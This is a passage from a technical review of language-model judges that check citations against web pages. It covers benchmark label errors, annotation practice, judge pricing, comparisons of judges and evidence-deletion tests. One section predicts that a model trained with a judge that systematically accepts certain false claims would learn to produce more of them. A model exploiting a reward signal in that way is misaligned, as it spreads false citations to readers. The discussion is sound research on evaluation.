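The same study tested few-shot prompting, which puts worked examples in the prompt. The researchers wrote nine examples, each with its reasoning, and 11 of the 12 general-purpose models improved. o1's score rose from 85.4 to 88.7, the highest in the study, and GPT-4o's rose from 83.3 to 87.3. GPT-4o scored between 86.4 and 87.4 with four other sets of examples, so the choice of examples made little difference to its score.

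But the instructions changed along with the examples. The prompt without examples allowed a claim that the document "strongly implied", while the prompt with examples required the judge to reject a claim if any of its information was missing from the document. GPT-4o's acceptance rate on GrayFacts fell from 85% to 62%, and o1's fell from 86% to 60%. Only Claude 3.7 Sonnet got worse on ClearFacts, and it was already much stricter than the others, having accepted only 56% of the ambiguous claims. This is what one would expect if much of the gain came from the stricter wording.

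Chen, Padmanabhan and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection*, ran a cleaner comparison by keeping the judge's instructions and adding three examples that the judge had previously gotten wrong. On four datasets, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's F1 score for detecting unsupported answers changed by at most about 0.01. Worked examples are easy to try, but a fair test also needs a run with the new instructions and no examples.

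MiniCheck was weakest on claims that take several steps to verify. On the 11 benchmarks with mostly simpler claims, it scored 86.7, against 90.9 for o1 with examples. On Hover, where a claim combines facts from several Wikipedia articles, the scores were 76.8 and 87.9. On CoverBench, which includes financial tables and other complex formats, they were 60.0 and 78.5.

Seo, Han and colleagues then trained their own 8-billion-parameter checker, ClearCheck, partly on artificial claims of this kind. A model took a fact from one Wikipedia article, wrote a question about it, answered the question from another article, and combined the resulting facts into a claim. To make unsupported claims, it removed some of the articles or changed a detail. ClearCheck scored about 84 on Hover, closing more than half of the gap, and 68 to 69 on CoverBench, closing about half.

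### Errors that models share with annotators

A review that starts from disagreements can't find pairs that the model and the annotator both got wrong. Nobody reread the 60% of pairs on which all four models agreed with the label, or the roughly 350 on which a model disagreed but its explanation failed a check. All of these kept their original labels.

The procedure can also favor models. If a single model selected the pairs, cleaning could only raise its score, because every correction would turn a disagreement into an agreement. Seo, Han and colleagues limited this bias by leaving the four selecting models out of the ranking. But the ranking still included o1, which comes from the same company as two of the four, and Llama 3.3, which is closely related to a third. The two Claude models have no such connection and still gained 10 and 12 points, so these relationships can't explain most of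 the improvement. General-purpose models may make similar errors even when different companies build them.

Another concern is that the reviewers saw the model's explanation, which had already passed three checks for plausibility, and their instructions encouraged them to consult ChatGPT. Nahum, Calderon and colleagues (2024) avoided this in *Are LLMs Better than Reported?*. They had a group of models judge 640 pairs from four datasets. Two of the researchers then relabeled the pairs on which the models disagreed with the label, without seeing either the original label or the models' verdict. Between 6% and 21% of the labels were wrong, depending on the dataset, and these errors accounted for a little under half of the disagreements.

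The rankings shifted in the same direction as in the later study. The AUC of GPT-4o, which was not used in the selection, rose from 0.81 to 0.91. DeBERTa-v3, a small model trained on other examples from the same datasets, fell from second to eighth of nine, probably because it had learned some of the annotators' mistakes. This supports the finding that label errors make large models look worse than they are, but these researchers also did not check pairs where the models agreed with the label.

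The errors that remain are probably mostly false acceptances. The published counts imply that at least about 70 of the 117 corrected pairs in the study by Seo, Han and colleagues had been labeled unsupported, as had most of the ambiguous pairs. The models that selected these pairs used the lenient prompt, so they mainly flagged labels that looked too strict. If an annotator and a lenient model both miss the same wrong detail, the pair stays in the set as "supported".

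Oversights like this are common in RAGTruth, one of the 14 benchmarks. *Retromorphic Testing with Hierarchical Verification for Hallucination Detection in RAG* (2026) examined 1,546 cases in which refined labels differed from the originals. In 676 of them, the original annotators had marked no passage as unsupported, but the refined labels included at least one. Generalizations that went beyond the source made up 39% of the newly marked passages, and errors in numbers or logic made up 25%.

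*DeepFact* (Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026) measured shared errors directly by hiding claims with known answers among those that specialists were checking in their own fields. Most of the hidden claims contained a deliberate error. The specialists judged only 60.8% of the hidden claims correctly, but their task was harder than reading one page because they had to check claims from AI-written reports against the research literature.

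The specialists then saw an AI agent's verdict and reasons. When the specialist had been wrong and the agent was right, the specialist changed to the right answer 80% of the time. When the specialist had been right and the agent was wrong, the specialist changed to the wrong answer 17% of the time. Both had been wrong on 11% of the claims, and the review corrected none of these. Two more rounds with stronger agents raised accuracy to 90.9%. Reading a model's reasons can help, but finding the errors that people and models share requires claims with known answers or a fresh check of pairs on which everyone agrees.

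### How to label pairs well

One annotator per pair is rarely enough. Chen and colleagues trained 18 people to label sentences against long documents and found that a single annotator was right about 77% of the time. When two agreed, they were right 89% of the time. For the first part of their dataset, the researchers used extra annotators only for the difficult sentences. They began with two annotators per sentence, added two more if those disagreed, and added another two if there was still no clear majority.

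Training also affects how reliable the labels are. Nahum and colleagues paid crowd workers with minimal qualifications to label 400 pairs, and the workers' agreement was barely better than chance (kappa 0.07). *Beyond fabrication* (2026), which traces numbers in AI-written papers to their sources, treated the first ten claims as practice and left them out of the results. Its annotators never saw the automatic checker's verdict. One annotator also relabeled 20 earlier claims, renamed and shuffled, to test their own consistency.

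Annotators need a way to mark a pair as ambiguous. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (2025) compares forcing a single answer with letting people mark every answer they find reasonable. With the second method, someone who thinks a remark may or may not be an apology can mark both "yes" and "no", but a forced choice would hide that doubt. The option to mark a pair as ambiguous has to be separate from partial support, because partial support is a definite verdict.

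Asking annotators to explain their labels helps to separate ambiguity from mistakes. In *VariErr NLI*, Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues (2024) had annotators label 500 pairs of sentences and explain each label, then judge whether the explanations justified the labels. A pair is ambiguous if two different labels both have valid explanations, while any label without a valid explanation is an error. Annotators checking a web page can simply quote the passage that their verdict is based on.

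Annotators should discuss their disagreements. In Nahum and colleagues' study, discussion raised agreement between the two experts (kappa) from 0.49 to 0.85. Of the labels that changed, 69% went from supported to unsupported, usually because one expert had noticed a problem the other had missed. A majority vote could easily have overruled the more careful reader.

Studies should report how well annotators agreed before they discussed their differences. In *Why Your Deep Research Agent Fails?* (2026), two annotators kept notes on about 8,800 items and independently reached a kappa of 0.83. Their agreement rose to 1.0 only because they then discussed and settled every difference. They spent 10 to 20 seconds on each item, compared with about four minutes in the study by Seo, Han and colleagues, so the two annotators may have overlooked some of the same errors.

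If discussion is too expensive, researchers can report results against one annotator's labels and again for only the claims on which both annotators agree, as *Beyond fabrication* does. The second figure will usually overstate the judge's accuracy, because it leaves out many of the hard cases. It can still show that a judge is less reliable on one label than on the other. In *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (2026), two annotators who couldn't see the automatic labels agreed with each other on 78% of 261 claims. Where they agreed, they confirmed 97% of one method's "supported" labels but only 65% of its "unsupported" ones.

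Using a language model to supply the labels saves money but can badly inflate a judge's measured accuracy. Chen and colleagues found that a judge was 93% accurate when scored against a model's labels, but 74% accurate when scored against the human labels.

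## Model size, price and accuracy

Careful human labeling takes minutes for each pair of claim and web page, so a model has to judge most pairs in any large evaluation. Models differ greatly in price, and it isn't obvious that the expensive ones judge citations more accurately.

### What one verdict costs

Providers charge by the token, a piece of text that averages about three quarters of an English word. They set one price for the tokens a model reads and a higher one for the tokens it writes:

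cost of one verdict = input tokens × input price + output tokens × output price

A judge's input is the page, the claim and the instructions, and the page makes up nearly all of it. The output is the verdict, any explanation, and any hidden reasoning, which is text the model writes before it answers. Users pay the output price for hidden reasoning even if they never see it.

Current models vary widely in price. Claude Haiku 5.5, a small model that Anthropic released in October 2026, costs $0.10 per million input tokens and $0.50 per million output tokens, according to its product page, *Claude Haiku 5.5*. Fable 5.2, the strongest model the company offers to all users, costs $8 and $40, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). The table applies these prices to 10,000 claim-page pairs with pages of 8,000 tokens each, or 80 million input tokens. The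 claims and instructions would add a few percent to that total.

| | Haiku 5.5 | Fable 5.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Reading the pages | $8 | $640 |
| Total with 100 output tokens per verdict | $8.50 | $680 |
| Total with 1,000 output tokens per verdict | $13 | $1,040 |
| Total with 5,000 output tokens per verdict | $33 | $2,640 |

Output tokens cost five times as much as input tokens on both models, so 1,600 tokens of reasoning cost as much as reading the whole page. Haiku 5.5 reasons by default, and its "effort" setting, which has five levels, controls how much. When the programmer Simon Willison asked it to draw a pelican on a bicycle at each level, the drawing cost 0.09 cents at the lowest and 3.4 cents at the highest (Willison, 2026, *Introducing Claude Haiku 5.5*). A verdict on one sentence should need much less reasoning than a drawing, but running a few dozen real claim-page pairs and checking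 the output tokens billed would still help in estimating a budget.

Long documents can be disproportionately expensive. Anthropic's *Pricing* estimates 2,500 tokens for an average web page, 25,000 for a large page of documentation and 125,000 for a research paper in PDF. Haiku 5.5 charges five times as much per token for prompts of more than 100,000 tokens. Reading that PDF in one prompt therefore costs 6.25 cents, 78 times as much as reading an 8,000-token page, although the PDF is only 16 times as long. Splitting it into two prompts would reduce the price to about 1.25 cents, but neither prompt would contain the whole paper.

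For a one-time audit, even the expensive model costs much less than human reviewers. One person would need about 670 hours to check 10,000 pairs at four minutes each, the pace of the reviewers who rechecked benchmark labels. Price matters more when the judge supplies rewards in training, because training can take millions of verdicts. A million verdicts on 8,000-token pages, with 1,000 output tokens each, would cost $1,300 with Haiku 5.5 and $104,000 with Fable 5.2.

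### Eight judges on the same pairs

The benchmark by Leung and colleagues, published in July 2026, directly tests whether more expensive models give better verdicts. They combined overviews of 25 topics, including beekeeping, black holes and the postal system, into one long report with links. They then changed about 60% of the claims, using 19 kinds of edit. Some edits gave a wrong date or swapped cause and effect, and others linked the claim to a real page about something else.

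The report yielded 624 pairs. Eight judges from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, all given the same prompts, gave separate yes-or-no verdicts on whether the page in each pair was relevant to the claim and whether it supported the claim. The table lists the judges by price per verdict, with the cheapest set to 1, based on the providers' prices in June 2026. Brackets show 95% intervals.

| Judge | Relative price | Relevance: F1 | Relevance: kappa | Support: F1 | Support: kappa |
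|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 1 | 0.851 | 0.523 | 0.649 (0.56–0.72) | 0.590 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 1.8 | 0.823 | 0.461 | 0.724 (0.66–0.78) | 0.653 |
| GPT-5-mini | 2.1 | 0.908 | 0.636 | 0.710 (0.64–0.78) | 0.649 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 5.5 | 0.888 | 0.542 | 0.671 (0.60–0.73) | 0.580 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 9.3 | 0.746 | 0.343 | 0.708 (0.64–0.77) | 0.632 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 14 | 0.819 | 0.463 | 0.670 (0.59–0.75) | 0.615 |
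| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 30 | 0.700 | 0.322 | 0.726 (0.65–0.79) | 0.675 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 49 | 0.866 | 0.551 | 0.750 (0.68–0.82) | 0.701 |

GPT-5-mini did best on relevance, at about a twenty-third of the price of Opus. But the F1 scores for relevance make all the judges look better than they are. The labels count 79.3% of the pairs as relevant, so a judge that passed every pair without reading it would score 0.885. Only GPT-5-mini and GPT-5.4-mini scored higher, and GPT-5.4-mini only barely did. The kappa column is more useful here because a judge that passed every pair would have a kappa of zero.

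All eight judges were too strict on relevance, passing between 42.9% and 72.0% of the pairs. The instructions probably caused much of this. Under them, a judge has to consider both whether the page discusses the same topic as the claim and whether it provides "supporting information". A calculus textbook that contradicts a claim about Taylor series is on topic but doesn't support the claim. Leung and colleagues identify this overlap as the most common source of disagreement about relevance. Sonnet came last, though it cost 30 times as much as the cheapest judge. A model of that quality can probably tell what a page is about, so its result may only mean that it gave more weight to supporting information.

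Opus has the highest F1 on support and the cheapest judge has the lowest, but all eight intervals overlap. The order of the other judges bears little relation to price. For example, the second-cheapest judge is close behind Sonnet and ahead of Gemini 3.1 Pro.

### Similar scores, different errors

Judges with similar F1 scores can make very different errors. About 115 of the 624 pairs are labeled as supported and about 509 as unsupported. The counts below for each kind of error are calculated from these totals and each judge's F1 and kappa, and could be off by two or three.

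| Judge | Supported pairs rejected, of 115 | Unsupported pairs accepted, of 509 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 54 | 12 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 21 | 50 |
| GPT-5-mini | 38 | 25 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 21 | 71 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 22 | 54 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 52 | 10 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 42 | 13 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 37 | 14 |

GPT-OSS-120B and GPT-5.4-mini have nearly the same F1 and kappa, but GPT-OSS-120B has the highest false-rejection rate of the eight models, at 47%, and GPT-5.4-mini has the lowest, at 18%. GPT-5.4-mini also accepts about six times as many unsupported pairs as GPT-OSS-120B.

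Within the Claude and Gemini families, the more expensive models are stricter. This raises their accuracy on a benchmark where four fifths of the pairs are unsupported, but it would lower their accuracy on ordinary reports. If 80% of the pairs were supported and each judge kept the error rates in the table, Flash Lite would be right about 83% of the time and Opus about 74%. Opus's lead therefore depends on the share of pairs that are supported. These figures aren't a forecast, because the error rates would probably change on easier pairs. By balanced accuracy, the average of sensitivity and specificity, Flash Lite ranks first at about 0.86 and Opus fourth at about 0.82.

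The judges caught most deliberate errors, rejecting about 86% of the claims with the subtlest edits, such as crediting the wrong person or mixing true and false details, and almost all claims edited to mean the opposite. Leung and colleagues conclude that the main problem is the rejection of good citations, so people who tune these judges should worry more about excessive strictness than about missed fabrications. That conclusion fits GPT-OSS-120B and Gemini 3.1 Pro better than GPT-5.4-mini, which wrongly accepts 14% of unsupported pairs, not far below its 18% rate of wrong rejections.

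### The same errors as a training reward

Suppose a model is trained by reinforcement learning, and each citation adds one point to its reward if the judge accepts it and subtracts one point if the judge rejects it. An uncited claim scores zero. With GPT-5.4-mini as the judge, a citation that supports its claim adds 0.63 points on average (0.817 − 0.183). With GPT-OSS-120B, it adds only 0.06 (0.53 − 0.47), so the model gains almost nothing by adding a good citation and may learn to cite less or to make vaguer claims that are easier to support.

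False acceptances do more harm when they follow a pattern. Random errors add noise and slow training, but the model being trained can't learn to exploit them. If the judge consistently accepts one kind of false claim, such as those that credit a finding to the wrong person, training steers the model toward making more of them.

Leung and colleagues trained no model with these judges, so the effects on training are predictions. In the earlier research they cite, Mahmoud and colleagues (2026) found that training with weak judges produced gains that disappeared when stronger judges assessed the results, while Burns and colleagues (2023) found that a strong model can improve under a weaker supervisor whose signal is roughly right. Citation training could produce either result, so a cautious developer would check the trained model with a different judge from the one that supplied the reward.

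### How far to trust the comparison

About 40% of the claims were left unedited, which should be around 250 pairs, but only 115 pairs are labeled supported, so more than half of the unedited claims were labeled unsupported too. Leung and colleagues say they kept the share of supported pairs low on purpose, but their edits account for only part of it. Perhaps the original overviews cited pages that lacked the facts, the parser attached links to the wrong sentences, or the downloaded text was incomplete. The labels could also be too strict, in which case some of the "unsupported" pairs that Flash Lite and GPT-5.4-mini accepted were good citations, and the strict judges are less accurate than they appear.

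Six models drafted the labels, and a person reviewed every label and decided the cases where the models disagreed. On support, the models were unanimous for 509 pairs and split on 115. (By coincidence, 509 pairs were also labelled unsupported and 115 supported.) For each unanimous pair, the reviewer started from six identical verdicts, which makes anchoring likely.

Two of the eight tested judges, GPT-5-mini and Opus 4.6, were also on the panel, and they lead on relevance and on support. On the unanimous pairs, they automatically agree with the labels unless the reviewer overruled the panel or the judge gave a different answer when asked again. Leung and colleagues argue that the split cases offer a comparison that doesn't depend on the panel. In those cases, GPT-5.4-mini rose to first place on support, with an F1 of 0.780, and Opus fell to 0.672. But this comparison is biased against the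 panel members, because at least one of them disagreed with the others on every split case. GPT-5.4-mini wasn't on the panel, so its errors didn't affect which cases were selected.

The judges may differ in accuracy even though their intervals overlap. The intervals are consistent with a true F1 of 0.80 for Opus and 0.58 for GPT-OSS-120B, a gap that would matter to most users. Because all eight judged the same pairs, testing the pairs on which two judges differ would have been more sensitive than comparing separate intervals. Narrowing the intervals from about ±7 points to ±2 would take about 12 times as many pairs, or roughly 7,600. The difference in false rejections (54 of 115 supported pairs against 21), however, is too large to be chance.

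Finally, all the pairs come from a single report, so the intervals don't reflect variation between reports. The result is a good reason to try a cheap judge first, on a sample of human-labeled pairs from the reports in question, but it isn't good evidence that the cheap judge will do as well as the expensive one.

### Small models trained for the task

Dedicated checkers cut the price further by doing only this task. The best-known example comes from *MiniCheck* (2024), which addresses the problem that even a short text can need many verdicts. In one set of AI-written biographies, each 110 to 150 words long, splitting a biography into single facts gave 26 to 41 claims. Checking each claim against five documents took 130 to 205 verdicts.

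Small models have difficulty because a mostly correct sentence can contain one wrong detail. In an example from the paper, the claim is that some airlines consider weather and labor problems beyond their control, but that experts disagree. In the cited interview, the expert accepts the weather excuse and rejects only the labor one. A checker has to notice that the interview supports only half of the claimed disagreement, and older small models often missed such errors. Few training examples contained errors like this, so the researchers used GPT-4 to generate more in two ways.

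The first way starts from a claim that a person wrote. GPT-3.5 splits the claim into facts, and for each fact GPT-4 writes two sentences that support it together but not separately. If the fact is that a bridge opened before a war, one sentence might give the date the bridge opened and the other the date of the war. GPT-4 then writes a document that includes all these sentences and so supports the claim. Next it rewrites the document without one of the sentences, such as the one that dates the war. The new document looks almost the same but no longer supports the claim. A checker trained on both documents can't succeed by matching topics or words.

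The second way starts from a real document, because invented documents may differ from those the checker will see in use. The researchers split the document into three parts and have GPT-4 summarize each part in one sentence. They then delete sentences from the part one at a time and use a model to check which facts in the summary the remaining text still supports. They also pair each summary with the other two parts, which may repeat some of its facts in different words.

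These methods produced about 14,000 examples. The researchers added 21,000 from ANLI, a set of entailment questions that earlier models had answered wrongly, and trained Flan-T5, a model with 770 million parameters. On ten datasets with human labels, the trained model beat earlier dedicated checkers by 4 to 10 points. It matched GPT-4 at a 400th of the cost, without first splitting sentences into separate claims.

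The same datasets, plus RAGTruth, became a public ranking called LLM-AggreFact. Checking all its examples can cost $100 with GPT-4 and as little as $1 with small models on one's own hardware, according to LLM-AggreFact's *A Leaderboard for Grounded Factuality*. That is a 100-fold difference rather than 400-fold, and the figure depends on the models and hardware. The post ranks a newer checker, Bespoke-MiniCheck-7B, first, ahead of general-purpose models from 2024 such as Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Bespoke Labs trained the checker on synthetic data from Llama 3.1 405B, a model almost 60 times its size. Bespoke Labs' *Bespoke MiniCheck* reports a score of 77.4% for the checker.

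A first-place ranking from 2024 is weak evidence of how a dedicated checker compares with today's general-purpose models. The 7-billion-parameter MiniCheck also did worse relative to general-purpose models after Seo, Han and colleagues cleaned the labels. Their own 2025 checker, ClearCheck, closed only about half of MiniCheck's gap with those models on claims that take several steps to verify. Dedicated checkers therefore seem competitive with older general-purpose models mainly on short texts and simple claims.

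Web pages are harder for small checking models. The documents in MiniCheck's synthetic training data average fewer than 200 words, while an 8,000-token page has about 6,000. A checker that splits such a page into windows and judges each one separately has many chances to accept an unsupported claim.

Vectara, which built a dedicated checker called HHEM, has moved away from relying on it. Since 2023, the company has run a public ranking of how often language models add unsupported information, using HHEM to detect it. *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* describes a new version of the ranking in which a general-purpose model judges the answers after seeing errors that people have marked in other answers. The researchers made the change because existing detectors have limitations, and they report that the marked examples substantially improve the model's judgments.

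### Falling prices

Dedicated checkers also save less money than they used to, because general-purpose models have become much cheaper. Claude Haiku 4.5, one of the eight judges in the comparison, cost $1 per million input tokens and $5 per million output tokens. A year later, its successor, Claude Haiku 5.5, costs a tenth as much per token. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Haiku 5.5* (2026) puts the average saving at around 75% rather than 90%, partly because the new model splits text into smaller tokens, so the same page counts as about 30% more of them. A judge that reads a lot and writes little should still save about 87%. That would bring Haiku from nine times the price of GPT-OSS-120B to nearly the same price, if GPT-OSS-120B's price hasn't changed since June.

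Large models are getting cheaper too. Anthropic charges 20% less per token for Fable 5.2 than for Fable 5.1, so a price comparison of judges can be out of date within months.

Haiku 5.5 costs about $10 for 10,000 pairs, so a dedicated checker can't save more than that. Speed and control are now better reasons to use one. Bespoke Labs says that its model answers in about 200 milliseconds on one modern graphics processor, which is fast enough to filter citations while a reader waits, although an 8,000-token page would presumably take longer. A company that runs its own checker can also keep confidential documents on its own machines and keep the model unchanged for as long as it likes, whereas a provider can retire a hosted model during a long evaluation.

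### Caching and batching

Reports often cite the same page several times, and a judge that handles each claim and page as a separate pair reads that page again for every claim. Prompt caching avoids most of the cost of rereading. The provider stores the processed opening of a prompt and charges less when a later prompt begins with the same text. Anthropic charges 1.25 times the normal input price to store text for five minutes, or twice the normal price for an hour. Each time a prompt reuses the stored text, it charges a tenth of the normal price for most models.

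If five claims cite one page and the page is cached, reading it for the first claim costs 1.25 times the normal price, and reading it for each of the other four costs 0.1 times the normal price. The total is 1.65 times the price of one normal reading instead of 5 times, a saving of two thirds. With ten claims, the saving is 78%. With only one claim, caching makes reading the page 25% more expensive, so it is worth using only for pages that more than one claim cites.

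A provider can reuse its processing of a page for several claims only if the page comes before the claim in the prompt. The prompts that Leung and colleagues used put the claim before the page, so two prompts about the same page share only the general instructions, and the provider has to process the page again for each claim. Reversing the order would fix this but might change some verdicts, so the new prompt needs its own check against human labels.

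One meaning of "batching" is submitting many requests together and collecting the answers later. Anthropic takes 50% off both input and output for this, which would lower the cost of 10,000 verdicts with 1,000 output tokens each from $13 to $6.50 on Haiku 5.5 and from $1,040 to $520 on Fable 5.2. The discount combines with caching, though requests about the same page may not run close enough together for the five-minute cache to help. This kind of batching suits audits, but not filters that have to answer while someone is waiting. For those filters, Fable 5.2 has a fast mode that writes up to 2.5 times as fast at twice the price.

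The other kind of batching puts several questions into a single prompt. Leung and colleagues made two calls per pair, one for relevance and one for support, and the judge read the page both times. Asking both questions at once would nearly halve the input. Asking about every claim that cites the page would reduce it further, with no need for a cache. But the judge's verdict on one claim might then influence the next, or the judge might give less attention to the last claims on a long list. Leung and colleagues leave open how batching affects the verdicts, so it should be tested on labeled pairs before any large run.

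### Sending only the hard pairs to an expensive judge

Escalation uses a cheap judge for every pair and an expensive one only where the first verdict seems uncertain. If the cheap judge costs 1 unit per pair, the expensive one costs 49, and 15% of pairs need both, the average cost is 1 + 0.15 × 49 = 8.35 units per pair, instead of 49 for the expensive judge alone. At 1,000 output tokens per verdict, judging 10,000 pairs this way with Haiku 5.5 and Fable 5.2 would cost $169, compared with $1,040 for Fable 5.2 alone.

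Accuracy depends on which 15% of claim-page pairs the cheap judge escalates. A judge that returns a score can escalate the pairs that score close to its threshold. Alternatively, two cheap judges can each check every pair, and the pairs they disagree on are escalated. In the comparison by Leung and colleagues, most pairs of judges agreed on 82% to 88% of verdicts, so this rule would escalate 12% to 18% of claim-page pairs. Using the two cheapest judges and sending 15% of claim-page pairs to Opus would cost about 10 units.

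A third option is to escalate every rejection, which makes sense when most citations are good. Given 1,000 pairs, 800 of them supported, the hypothetical judge from the first section rejects 240, 80 of them wrongly. Sending all 240 to a perfect second judge would cost 12.8 units per pair and raise accuracy from 88% to 96%. The other 40 errors would remain because they are bad citations that the cheap judge accepted. Catching them would require escalating the 760 accepted pairs as well, which would leave little reason to use the cheap judge.

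Checking where cheap judges disagree also fails to catch a bad citation that both accept. However, the flags of GPT-4o and the dedicated checker AttrScore-3B overlapped so little that a second, different checker can clearly find errors that the first one missed.

Escalation also helps only if the expensive judge is better on the pairs that reach it, which an overall score doesn't show. When the labeling panel split on support, no member matched the human decision more than 67% of the time. Opus had a lower F1 on these pairs than GPT-5.4-mini, at nine times the price. Opus was on the panel, so selecting pairs that split the panel counts against it, but a pair that is hard for a cheap judge may also be ambiguous. Having people label a sample of the escalated pairs before paying for escalation would show whether the second judge gets more of them right than the first. If it doesn't, the money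 would be better spent on having a person decide those pairs.

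## When the judge relies on what it already knows

Language models learn many facts in training, and a judge may use those facts when it should use the page. Two judges can agree on a wrong verdict because both learned in training whether the claim is true.

A judge may pass a true, widely known claim even when the cited page doesn't support it. For example, it may pass the claim that Queen is a British rock band formed in London when the page is a concert review that never mentions where the band formed. A judge can also make the opposite error when a page contradicts what the model learned. If a recent page names a company's new chief executive and the claim repeats the name, a judge trained before the appointment may fail the claim because its training data named the previous one.

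A judge needs some outside knowledge to understand a page, such as which three films make up a trilogy. Using outside knowledge to supply a fact the page lacks is different, but some prompts don't clearly separate the two. The French prompt in *Towards a rigorous evaluation of RAG systems* (2025) requires the judge to fail a sentence if any of its information can't be deduced from the sources. It then allows the judge to use its knowledge of the world when the information is insufficient or ambiguous.

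Ordinary accuracy tests can easily miss this problem, because a judge that ignores every page may score nearly as well as one that reads them. *How Robust Are Automated Fact-Checking Systems?* (Usmanova, Iklassov and colleagues, 2026) tested Claude Opus 4.8 on 63 claims from AVeriTeC, a set of real-world claims with evidence from the web. The model got 87.3% right with the evidence that human annotators had collected and 81.0% right with no evidence, a difference of four claims.

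### Deleting the evidence and judging again

A better test is to take the evidence away and see whether the verdict changes. Deng, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Evidence-Grounded Fact-Checking in LLMs via Multi-Round Evidence Ablation*, did this in several rounds:

1. The judge reads a claim and a set of sentences. It answers "support", "refute" or "not enough information" and lists the sentences it relied on.
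2. A program deletes those sentences.
3. The judge reads the claim again with the remaining sentences and gives a new verdict.
4. The program deletes the newly cited sentences, and the cycle continues until there have been four rounds of deletion.

The full text supports or refutes every claim in the test, so the first verdict should be "support" or "refute" and should change to "not enough information" once the evidence is gone. Deng and colleagues measure a_r, the share of verdicts that match the original label after r rounds of deletion. They divide it by a₀, the accuracy before any deletion, to get the fraction of the initial accuracy that remains, g_r = a_r / a₀. If a judge relies only on the text, its g_r should be close to zero once the evidence is gone.

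They report three scores, and higher is better for each. Immediate sensitivity is 1 − g₁, the fraction of the initial accuracy lost after the first deletion. End-state retention, despite its name, is the fraction lost after the last deletion, 1 − g₄. Ideal offset is 1 minus the average of a₁ to a₄.

Suppose a judge gets 80 of 100 claims right at first and, after rounds one to four, 36, 24, 18 and 16 of its verdicts match the original labels. Then g₁ is 0.36 / 0.80 = 0.45, so immediate sensitivity is 0.55. Since g₄ is 0.16 / 0.80 = 0.20, end-state retention is 0.80. The average of the four later accuracies is 0.235, so the ideal offset is 0.765. This score isn't divided by the initial accuracy, so it makes a judge that was often wrong at first look better than it should.

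The table shows the percentage of initial accuracy that remained after one deletion and after four. FEVER and Climate-FEVER use evidence from Wikipedia, while SciFact and Check-COVID use scientific and medical sources.

| Model | FEVER | Climate-FEVER | SciFact | Check-COVID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 56, then 32 | 63, then 27 | 52, then 7 | 55, then 7 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 40, then 17 | 45, then 18 | 38, then 3 | 47, then 7 |
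| Qwen 2.5 32B | 33, then 5 | 20, then 0 | 26, then 0 | 31, then 0 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 45, then 22 | 25, then 3 | 37, then 1 | 34, then 3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 25, then 2 | 26, then 3 | 24, then 2 | 29, then 4 |

The results don't fully support Deng and colleagues' conclusion that current models rely more on their own knowledge than on the evidence. After one round of deletion, only Llama kept more than half of its initial accuracy, and after four rounds, 12 of the 16 figures for the other models are below 5%. The models do seem to use memory for some claims, since every figure above 10% after four rounds comes from the two Wikipedia datasets, whose facts the models have probably seen many times in training.

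The researchers also examined Llama's internal state. As they deleted evidence, it moved toward the state Llama has when it judges the claim from general knowledge, with no document. This fits the memory explanation, but deleting sentences also makes the prompt more like one without a document, so some of the movement would happen even if Llama weren't relying on memory.

### Sentences that still support the claim

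A judge may also keep its verdict for a good reason. If a page states the same fact twice and the judge cites only one mention, deleting that mention leaves the other to support the claim.

Repeating the deletion reduces this problem, because a judge that finds the second mention should cite it in the next round. But this works only if the judge cites the right sentences. On FEVER, Llama cited 69% of the sentences that annotators had marked as evidence, and 44% of the sentences it cited weren't marked. Models also sometimes cited sentences that didn't exist, which left the program nothing to delete. Some of Llama's persistence may therefore come from poor citing rather than memory.

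Deng and colleagues acknowledge that they can't guarantee the removal of every supporting sentence. They tried to find unmarked evidence when preparing their training data, but the test deletes only what the judge cites. People could check a sample of the verdicts that didn't change to see whether the remaining text supports the claim, which would show how many of those verdicts are errors. Until someone does this, the figures after the first deletion are best treated as upper limits on how much the judge relies on memory.

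### Training with the evidence removed

Deng and colleagues then trained Llama 3.1 8B to change its verdict when the evidence is removed. Each training claim appears twice, once with the full text and once with the evidence sentences taken out. For the full text, the correct output is the original label and the evidence sentences. For the shortened text, it is "not enough information" with no evidence. The training penalizes errors on both copies equally. MiniCheck's training data similarly contrasted documents with and without a crucial sentence.

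The second copy would be misleading if it still contained support for the claim, so the researchers had GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and Qwen 2.5 32B look for evidence that the annotators hadn't marked. If at least two of the models selected a sentence, the researchers added it to the marked evidence.

The table compares this method with ordinary training on the full text alone. Each cell shows the accuracy with the full text, then the percentage of that accuracy left after one deletion. All the training claims came from FEVER.

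| Dataset | Llama before training | Ordinary training | Paired training |
|---|---|---|---|
| FEVER | 83%, 56% remained | 96%, 89% remained | 96%, 1% remained |
| SciFact | 83%, 52% remained | 90%, 90% remained | 89%, 8% remained |
| Climate-FEVER | 69%, 63% remained | 84%, 96% remained | 75%, 4% remained |
| Check-COVID | 83%, 55% remained | 88%, 91% remained | 89%, 7% remained |

Ordinary training raised the judge's accuracy, but its verdicts then barely changed when the evidence was removed. This may have less to do with memory than with the training data, which contained no claims labeled "not enough information", because a model trained without that answer will probably stop giving it.

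Paired training nearly eliminated the persistence, including on the three datasets that the model hadn't trained on. Better citing can't explain much of this, because on SciFact GPT-4o-mini found slightly more of the marked evidence than the trained model did (75% against 73%) but kept 37% of its accuracy after the first deletion, compared with 8% for the trained model. The method also worked on Qwen 2.5 7B. On Climate-FEVER, though, accuracy with the full text was 10 points lower after paired training than after ordinary training, so the model may have learned to answer "not enough information" too often.

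Deng and colleagues excluded claims paired with an intact page that never contained the fact, which is the case that matters most for checking citations. The trained model might partly be detecting that sentences have been cut from a page, for example from an abrupt change of subject. Testing it on intact pages that don't support the claim would settle this.

### Pages that contradict the model

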